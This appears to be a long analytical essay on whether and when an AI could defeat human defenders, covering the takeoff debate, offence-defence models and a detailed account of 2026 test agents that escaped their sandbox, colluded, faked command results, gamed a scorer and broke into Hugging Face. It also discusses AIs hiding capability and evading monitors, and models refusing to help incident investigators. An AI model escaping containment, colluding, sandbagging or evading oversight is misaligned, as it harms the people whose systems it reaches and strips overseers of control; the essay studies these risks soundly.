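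It is hard to say which side gains more from the missing rules. The extra options favour whoever is better at finding them, which by assumption is the AI. But most of them also require equipment, access or helpers, and people would start with nearly all of those. The beginner who beat Leela had stripped it of pieces until it had almost no moves left. People could similarly try to limit what an AI can reach, which would be easier before the AI had collected resources of its own.

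## Whether the advantage arrives as a step or a slope

People have the most time to limit what an AI can reach if its chance of winning rises slowly, but that chance might jump instead.

Suppose an AI would have a 1 percent chance of winning a contest held in any year through 2034, and a 99 percent chance from 2035 onwards (these numbers are invented too). Knowing whether the contest comes before or after the jump would be enough to predict the winner with 99 percent confidence. Delaying the contest from 2031 to 2032 would not change the AI's chance of winning, but delaying it from 2034 to 2035 would raise that chance from 1 percent to 99 percent.

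Now suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points a year, from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2040. In most contests during that decade, either side could win, and each year of delay lowers people's chance by ten points.

The shape of the curve also affects when the AI acts. An AI that foresees a jump has a strong reason to wait for it, so people might see no serious attempt until one succeeds. On a slope, each further year of waiting adds proportionally less to the AI's advantage, so an AI at serious risk of losing its opportunity should try partway up, when it might well fail.

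### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the advantage as arriving in a step. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish "before", when the AI is still too weak to win, from "after", when it could not lose, and call the gap between the two the "greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning a superintelligence. Nobody would survive a failed test after the gap, so engineers have to test their methods before it, and those methods must then work the first time after it.

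Engineers get many tries with weaker AIs. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that success with those would carry over to stronger ones, because the AI is more capable after the gap and a takeover that was hopeless before is now worth attempting. Kraus reports that they compare the problem to a spacecraft, which engineers can test on Earth without learning whether it will survive near Mars.

They don't think slow growth would help much. In the book's online appendix, they imagine people trying to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once they are mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

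A colleague at MIRI makes the same point with an analogy about an army. A ruler who fears a coup gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army still becomes large enough for a coup eventually, and the ruler can learn little about what the general will do then from his good behaviour while a coup was hopeless. Even reading the general's mind might not save the ruler. He could catch the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet and somehow train him to stop, but the training would have to keep working once a coup could succeed.

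The army is a better comparison than the dragons because it includes the ruler's attempts to fix the problem. It shows that a gradual rise can still cross a threshold. But it also assumes the threshold is sharp, with a coup hopeless below it and certain to succeed above it. Real generals have attempted coups with roughly even chances, and some have lost.

### Microsoft and the asteroid

Barnett and colleagues reject a sharp line between an AI that people could easily shut off and one that could easily take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of the middle ground, since nobody could easily shut it off, but it could not easily take over the world.

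They also imagine parents genetically engineering smarter children for many generations. The enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but people would have more than one try at making the engineering safe, since they could watch each generation and adjust. As for the dragons, Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

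Microsoft shows that the middle ground exists, but not that AIs would stay in it for long. The company has been there for decades because laws and competitors constrain it and its employees would refuse to help it conquer anyone. An AI that was improving quickly might pass through in months. The engineered children are a closer comparison because each generation is stronger than the last, but a human generation takes a couple of decades, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

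In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for Asterisk magazine, Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capability, which they hardly defend. Their claim that humanity gets only one shot at the real test assumes, in her view, that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that they have spent plenty of time there.

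Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones past the point of no return. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of human evolution, in which our ancestors, once their brains had grown several times larger, shot past chimpanzees in ability. He thinks a similar break in AI is far from certain.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, argued in a LessWrong reply to Clara Collier that the book's argument does not need an AI that rapidly improves itself. Sable, the AI in the book's fictional story, can't improve itself much until after it has beaten humanity. Harms also says Yudkowsky thinks present research is insufficient, not irrelevant.

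Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, people might learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

Collier answered that this is true only by definition. A superintelligence able to take over the world can do so, but a misaligned superintelligence might not be able to. She thinks there may be a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts and still can't defeat humanity alone. For example, the biologists she has asked doubt that an AI could design the weapons in these stories without many slow experiments. She says no particular IQ is enough for world domination, because the result also depends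 on how people and other AIs respond.

Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't make a lost contest reversible. But Collier is right that the AI's intelligence alone can't determine the point at which it could win, because that point depends on the capability gap, and better defences would move it. If the advantage grows gradually, people can learn from contests with weaker AIs, but some of those contests could be fatal.

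The two sides also disagree about how sudden the Sable story is. Sable's makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has found a way around its restrictions. Collier calls this a radical break. She asked why the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help contain Sable if it were only a stronger version of them. Another participant replied that Sable was clever enough to act on thoughts that were not new, citing the book's statement that models had considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024.

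One answer to Collier's question is that repairs are often shallow. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get forbidden answers more easily by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to suggest that a safeguard may fail when an AI starts to think in unfamiliar terms. But the loophole was also an early, harmless failure that the companies could study, and Barnett and colleagues are counting on such failures.

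### Would weaker AIs change the world first?

An older dispute between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano underlies this one. Christiano wrote the essay *Takeoff Speeds* in 2018, and the two argued about it at length in an online chat in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano believes that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is merely very powerful. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could have spent half as much on an AI that would transform the economy, and made enormous profits. A rival could also have bought a large military advantage earlier and more cheaply, and used it to stop the company.

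Christiano offered a way to check this. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

If he is right, governments, companies and armies will all be using strong AIs by the time a superintelligence exists, just as the cavalry of 1825 would have bought machine guns and then tanks before it met a modern army. The capability gap between these defenders and the superintelligence would therefore grow much more slowly than the superintelligence's own ability.

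Yudkowsky replied that a machine can be almost the same as its successor and still do almost nothing. An hour before the first nuclear reactor worked, it was a pile of uranium and graphite just short of sustaining a chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the reaction sustains itself only if their number doesn't shrink. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, but grow to about 22 billion if each is 1.001 times as large. Yudkowsky thinks AIs that improve themselves could have a similar threshold.

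Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* questions the comparison with a nuclear reactor. A reactor below the threshold dies down because it loses neutrons, but an AI doesn't lose the improvements it has made. So any AI that can keep improving itself, however slowly, is in some sense above the threshold. By that standard the process had begun by 2021, when programming assistants started to make AI researchers slightly faster.

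Yudkowsky also thinks weaker AIs may hardly affect the economy, because regulators would hold them back. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time if approval still took years. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world abruptly ends. In that case, the defenders would be almost as they are now, even if AI had improved steadily.

Yudkowsky's point about concealment matters most for the date of a contest. He argues that before any AI can fully hide its actions from its operators, one will be able to hide 95 percent of what its actions mean. He expects this earlier AI to do nothing, because it doesn't want to be caught, and the later one, which is only slightly better at hiding, to attack. A small change in ability would then produce a complete change in behaviour, and people would have no earlier, clumsier attack to learn from.

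This assumes that the weaker AI knows its limits and loses little by waiting. If it overestimates how well it can hide its intentions, or expects its makers to replace it next month, it may act while people can still catch it.

Yudkowsky also objects that the picture of well-armed defenders assumes their AIs are on their side, which would require the alignment problem to be largely solved already. If nobody knew how to align a strong AI, every company and army that adopted one would be adding a possible enemy. Weaker AIs could therefore fight for humanity or against it, and Christiano's story favours humanity only if they are reliable as well as useful.

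### Smooth ability, smooth odds and time to react

Much of this argument conflates how steadily AI improves, how steadily its chance of winning rises, and how much time people have to respond, though these don't necessarily go together.

Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Although the rate of progress is constant, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year it goes from 5 to 15, while society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

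The chess rating formula shows how the odds of a contest could change in the same way. Suppose an AI starts 200 rating points behind its defenders and gains 100 points on them every year. The table compares its chance of winning a single game with its chance of winning most games in a 101-game match, assuming no draws and independent games.

| Year | AI's lead in points | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
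|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 24% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +100 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 4 | +200 | 76% | Over 99.9% |

The AI's ability grows at a constant rate, and its chance of winning a single game rises gently. But luck evens out over a long match, so even a small advantage becomes decisive, and the AI's chance of winning the match goes from almost zero to near certainty in two years. A takeover that depended on one surprise attack would be more like the single game, while a long struggle made up of many separate encounters would be more like the match, and the AI's chance of winning it would rise much more steeply.

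A steep win curve doesn't have to take people by surprise. Anyone who watched the individual games would see the AI winning about a quarter of them two years before it had an even chance in the match. That is useful warning if people know the match is coming and the AI plays its best. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that might hide its ability. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be less clever for the year it takes to get there.

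A smooth rise can still be too fast. One philosopher guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in a single year. At that rate, the two-year climb in the table would take five to eight months. Governments could watch it happen and still fail to agree on a response in time.

People would also have to know which point on the graph mattered. Researchers can measure how well a language model predicts text, and that score has improved fairly steadily. But one commenter on Astral Codex Ten's essay observed that nobody could have worked out beforehand which scores would make a model useful and which would leave it a toy. In the same way, people can use a trend to estimate next year's score well and still not know whether an AI with that score could win.

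### The forecasts and the evidence since

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet because both expected fairly steady growth until very late. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and Christiano lost. Christiano had put the chance of a sudden takeoff at about a third and said that losing might raise it to a half. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, since it shows that AI improved faster than Christiano expected but not that the improvement was sudden.

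Christiano's forecast about money has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano predicted that AI would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually trillions before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded close to impossible on his view, largely because of regulation. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more than the year before. Not all of that is for AI, and it is short of trillions, but regulation has clearly not kept investors away.

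Christiano also expected a stage when AI would double the speed of AI research as a whole. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI, Claude, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This fits his view that automation comes before superintelligence, although the rise was steep. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share that Claude led doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

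Tests of ability show both a slope and a step. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, and it reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores rose much more abruptly on *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about half a percent. By early September, the foundation had measured 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup.

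Christiano can cite the steady trend in the index, and Yudkowsky can cite the sudden success on the puzzles. Neither result measures an AI's chance of beating defenders who are also improving. But together they show that AIs can go from failing nearly every task of a certain kind to passing most of them within six months, while a broad measure of their ability stays close to its trend.

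## Defences and human responses at the time

An AI can improve every year and still lose ground to the people it would have to beat, if their defences improve faster.

Suppose an AI starts 200 chess rating points ahead of its defenders and gains 300 points a year, while they gain 400. At the start it has a 76 percent chance of winning a game, if we ignore draws. After two years the AI is 600 points stronger, but its chance of winning has fallen to 50 percent, and after four years to 24 percent. If the defenders gained only 200 points a year, its chance would instead rise to 91 percent in two years. The AI improves at the same rate in both cases, so its progress alone isn't enough to predict whether its chance of winning will rise or fall.

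### Defenders with AI of their own

The most obvious way for defences to keep up is for defenders to use AI too. Kraus thinks that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A superintelligence might struggle against that many agents and people if they all wanted to stop any single AI from taking over.

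Kraus also finds several places in the Sable story where ordinary precautions might have stopped the AI. Its makers could have taken warning when Sable began to think in a language their monitoring tools couldn't interpret. Better security at the company and at biology laboratories would have made it harder for Sable to steal a copy of itself and start a plague. Cheap, fast models could have read everything it wrote. None of these precautions requires an AI as clever as Sable, but people would need to have them in place before Sable acted.

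Yudkowsky and Soares answer, much as Yudkowsky answered Christiano, that people couldn't rely on the defending agents, which might collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent such collusion.

How badly a defence that relies on AI agents could fail depends on how similar the agents are. A government might rely on 1,000 AI guards, each with a 20 percent chance of joining an attacker. If the guards choose independently, the government would lose about 200 of them. If they are copies of one model and all make the same choice, it has a 20 percent chance of losing them all.

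### Whether extra effort helps attack or defence

Strong AI would give attackers and defenders more skilled labour at the same time. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked which side gains when both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

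When both sides have few soldiers, the defender can't cover a long border, and an attacker who adds troops can go through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, there are no gaps left. Software is similar because an attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't already found and fixed.

A small model shows the effect. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore:

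1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of having a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

If the world is near the top of this table, better AI will make software less safe for some years, then safer. An AI that attacked during those years would be more likely to succeed than one that attacked before or after them.

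In the model, defenders fix every flaw they find and nobody adds new ones. Both assumptions favour defenders, because companies often install repairs late and programmers write new code all the time. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the attacker's chance in the last row would be 63 percent.

### An undefended test network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure how much of a full network attack AI models can carry out. A complete takeover takes 32 steps. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

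These results measure attack alone. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the AI lost nothing by setting off alarms. If an attacker carried out every step perfectly but had a 5 percent chance of being noticed and shut out at each one, only about 19 percent of its attacks would reach the end. With a 10 percent chance at each step, about 3 percent would.

To estimate a real attacker's chances, we need to know how often people notice an intrusion and how quickly they act on it. An accident in July 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence about both.

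### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the tasks in the test may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

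METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, went to OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as Hugging Face had thought. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have cheated without breaking into anything.

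The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the date on which Hugging Face cut the agents off.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After a server fails, staff discover that agents control it. They take it offline and replace it |
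| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its tests of hacking ability |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
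| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family |

### Alarms that nobody followed up

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The June 27 decision is the clearest example, because on-call staff had already found that agents were using a server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network.

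Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that people who saw an AI openly plotting would find a reason to carry on. His prediction fits June 27 quite well, though the agents were plotting to cheat on a test and the leaders responsible for dealing with incidents didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. It fits July 5 less well, because the staff discovered that day that the agents controlled the server and took it offline within hours.

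The replacement server came online early on July 6, and less than 47 hours later agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI only resumed the tests on July 7, so the agents needed about a day at most. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defenders had fixed the flaws they knew about, but many others remained undiscovered.

OpenAI now plans to use several independent controls, so that an agent has to get past all of them. If three controls each stop 90 percent of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. That would be good protection against a single agent, but if 1,200 agents each made one attempt, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70 percent. In July one agent's success could help hundreds of others, because the agents shared what they found.

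A large group of attackers also sets off more alarms. Suppose one attempt in 200 triggers an alarm that leads somebody to shut everything down. This competing event is five times as likely on each attempt as a successful escape, so the agents' chance of escaping before the shutdown is about 17 percent. If the staff ignore half the alarms, it rises to 29 percent. For the defenders, responding to alarms can matter as much as making escape harder.

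### How long the response took

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder spreading through its systems over the weekend. It adds that the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

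An AI-assisted monitoring system eventually alerted the company to the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, several security tools had already raised signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or taken them seriously enough. The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems for up to 58 hours. According to the company's report, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents copied private source code and passwords, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to the test.

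The defenders cut the agents off, but the attack had already weakened by then. METR found that a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, including every one it had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. METR doesn't know why they stopped. We can't tell how Hugging Face would have done if the full group had kept attacking for another week.

It took longer to find out whose agents they were. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know which model the system used. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

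OpenAI discovered the agents' connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. The alert that led to the discovery came from the agents' July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert, and by then the agents had obtained login details for the monitoring tool that raised it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

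OpenAI says it took nine days from the break-in to identify the source. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that the company realised its agent was responsible after reading Hugging Face's July 16 announcement. OpenAI's report is more detailed, but METR did not check this part because OpenAI's response was outside the scope the two organisations had agreed.

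The delay mattered because Hugging Face could only block the agents from its own systems. OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know it needed to, and other OpenAI agents were still breaking into new systems six days after Hugging Face had cut off the original attack. A more dangerous AI could use those six days to look for another target.

Slow identification can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model. Kraus had found it implausible that the intelligence agencies in the Sable story kept blaming human hackers for an AI's attacks. The July case partly supports him. Hugging Face recognised within days that the attacker was an AI, but the AI's makers did not recognise it as theirs until July 20.

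### Defences that were switched off

OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards in its products to measure the most its models could do. Afterwards it repeated the test with the instructions and software from its products and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could drop by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

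These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, from tests designed after the company knew what had gone wrong, and a future attack might look different. But they show that a list of available defences can mislead a forecaster, because the capability gap on July 11 depended on which defences were running that day.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem with safeguards. It wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but leading commercial models refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access.

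The choice of GLM-5.2 is also relevant to the dispute over whether defending AIs would change sides. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about collusion looks better founded after July. METR studied 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined it, though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Many wanted to help the other agents, and some ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks.

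But that 90 percent comes from an unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the conversation, and those that did had usually been looking for a way to cheat. They were also trying to fool the same scorer and ran on models from the same company. GLM-5.2 had a different maker and worked for the defenders throughout, although nobody tried to recruit it. Defenders who use AIs from several makers therefore seem less likely to lose all of them at once, which gives Kraus some support.

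### The incidents that nobody catches

The agents in July were very far from being able to defeat humanity, but they still acted without permission in ways that could get them caught. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anyone who expects AIs to behave perfectly until they are sure of winning has to explain these incidents.

One explanation is that the agents were only trying to get a good test score. None of these AIs is known to have attempted a takeover, so the incidents don't directly test whether an AI that wanted to take over would wait. But they do make it less plausible that every AI will be careful about when it breaks the rules.

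The agents in the July case made little effort to hide from people, so the case does not show that people will usually catch an AI that misbehaves. METR found that the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. An AI trying to stay hidden from its makers would probably have avoided crashing a server with its messages.

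It is also hard to estimate the total number of incidents from the number known, because nobody knows what share people catch. Thirty known incidents would mean about 33 in total if people catch 90 percent, but 300 if they catch 10 percent. A company could estimate this share by staging harmless break-ins without telling its security staff and counting how many they noticed, although real attackers might be harder to spot.

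Even the records of known incidents may be incomplete. METR read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' thoughts and actions, and in at least 96 of them an agent had faked the result of a command. These fakes were small experiments, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's finding is a reason for caution, because METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

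Yudkowsky would object that all these response times come from the wrong kind of attack. He expects a treacherous turn in which the AI kills everyone within about a second, using technology that people don't have. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether people need five hours or nine days to respond, and only defences already in place could help. The July record is more relevant to an earlier and weaker attacker, which would need days to gain control and could lose it while people were working out what had happened.

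### If nobody can switch it off

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. If an AI had copied itself to machines in many countries, no single owner could stop it.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, considered three last resorts for that situation. Governments could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics, shut down the internet everywhere, or release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or take computing power away from it.

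None of these measures looked dependable. The explosions and the shutdown would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to save and might still miss some copies, while the hunting programs could themselves get out of control. Vermeer's analysis starts after the AI has spread and ordinary methods have failed, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is. The analysis is a strong argument for acting earlier, in the hours when an AI still runs on one company's machines.

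An AI that escaped human control might still be unable to kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tested the idea that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for an AI to wipe them out, by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate.

They found that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause by any of these routes, but they could not rule it out. The hardest part would be finding the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive. The AI would also need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, keep them running without human maintenance, and deceive or persuade people along the way.

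Each of those requirements gives defenders something to watch for. An AI that still depends on people to repair its power stations, for example, would destroy itself by killing them all. But an AI could win a decisive contest without causing extinction, by keeping enough people alive to do the maintenance and preventing them from ever regaining control. The study covers dangers that people already understand, so it can't settle the matter for those who expect a superintelligence to invent new ones.

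## Unforeseen mechanisms and stalled trends

A superintelligence might win by a method that nobody has thought of. People who hold the eventual-advantage claim think this doesn't weaken their forecast, because an AI would have so many ways to win that it hardly matters which one it used. MIRI compare humanity's possible futures to lottery tickets, most of which lose. They add that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to work.

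The argument is strong if the routes are independent. If an AI has ten routes to victory, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Proving that one of them is impossible only lowers this to 87 percent.

An AI's possible routes to winning can share a step. Most of them would require it to escape from its makers' computers, or to work on them unnoticed for a long time. If it has a 30 percent chance of managing this, and then about a 90 percent chance that at least one of ten routes works, its overall chance is 27 percent. Adding a hundred more routes that depend on the same step couldn't raise that above 30 percent.

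A single development can also make many routes harder at once. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Drought, war or crop disease could each have caused such famines. Famines killed far fewer people than he expected, partly because farmers in Asia planted new kinds of wheat and rice that yielded much more.

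A forecaster who can't foresee the AI's best method can't foresee the obstacles to it either. MIRI would presumably reply that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding surprises. That reply is reasonable for a superintelligence but weaker for an early AI that is only slightly better than people at a few things.

### What the route decides

Even if every route ends in an AI victory, some take much longer than others. MIRI points out that many takeover stories involve machines or microbes that copy themselves, and that these need fewer doublings than people expect. Going from one machine to a trillion takes 40 doublings, which is 40 days if the machines double daily but more than six years if they double every two months. At the slower rate, people would have far more time to notice.

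The forum essay *Foom & Doom 1* gives a larger example. It predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the human brain does, eventually will. The table compares this forecast with the usual one, in which language models keep improving.

| | Language models keep improving | A brain-like AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Computers needed for training | Giant data centres | Roughly one gaming graphics card |
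| Who could build it | A few very large companies | Tens of thousands of groups and people around the world |
| Research between the first impressive version and superintelligence | Millions of person-years, by one estimate | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Public use before a takeover | Years | None |

Inspecting data centres could be a good defence against a smarter AI built from language models, but would be almost useless against a brain-like one. Collier reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Someone who needed only one gaming card for a brain-like AI would be well within that limit.

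The figures for brain-like AI are guesses. The essay's main evidence is the brain, which learned to farm and build rockets even though its design fits in a fairly small genome. This shows that an efficient learning method exists, but not that the last steps towards it will take 30 person-years rather than 30,000. The author also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that was possible years earlier, though it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases.

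Someone who doesn't know how AI would win can still believe that it will one day be able to, which is the ability reading. The contest reading, that AI will win the first decisive contest, is harder to defend without knowing the route to winning, because the route affects when the contest comes, what the AI needs for it and which defences would help.

### The AI that people expected in the 2000s

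AI's history provides a test, because the warnings of the 2000s were about a kind of AI that was never built. Collier describes how Yudkowsky, in his essays from that decade, imagined programs that people would write by hand. One of them would become better than people at AI research, improve itself repeatedly, and soon surpass all of humanity. A small team might build it on modest computers. Like most AI researchers at the time, Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks, which learn from examples, and he has since admitted this was a mistake.

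Language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and their makers have improved them largely by using more computers. Several large companies build them in public view, and by September 2025 ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users.

The belief that machines could become far more capable than people survived this change and now has better evidence. As Collier says, the most convincing reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI exists and keeps improving.

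The idea of AI improving AI survived in a different form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, as long as each round of improvements makes the next easier. It need not involve one program rewriting itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a change at one company, where people wrote all the code at first and AI agents now sometimes write entire files.

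The assumptions of a small team, modest computers and an unprepared world have not held so far. Defenders have had years to study AI and can use it themselves. But other changes have made things worse for them. In the 2000s, people debated whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, whereas companies now deliberately connect their AIs to the internet.

Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion didn't change at all even though the technology changed completely. In 2006 Yudkowsky thought an AI's values would warp while it improved itself, even if people had written them in by hand. The 2025 book argues that AIs will have alien values because people can't write an AI's values in by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. Collier then asks why the book devotes a chapter to how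 people build AI today.

A conclusion can survive a change like this because it is robust, or because it never depended on the evidence. Robustness is a plausible explanation for the ability reading, which never assumed a particular kind of program. But the change affected how much warning people get, who has AI and how easily an AI can reach the outside world. Anyone who had estimated the odds of the first contest should therefore have revised them, up or down. If a brain-like AI did appear, much of the old picture would apply again.

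### Losing control without a contest

People could also lose control without any AI ever fighting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to paying workers, whose spending largely decides what companies make. If AIs could do the work, companies would gain by replacing their staff, and those that refused would lose customers to competitors that had switched to AI. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters.

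People could respond by passing laws to protect their jobs and incomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those laws and public opinion. People might remain quite rich while gradually losing their say in what the economy is for, or AIs might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A stall could interrupt this route too, but it would have to come early, because an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to replace most office workers.

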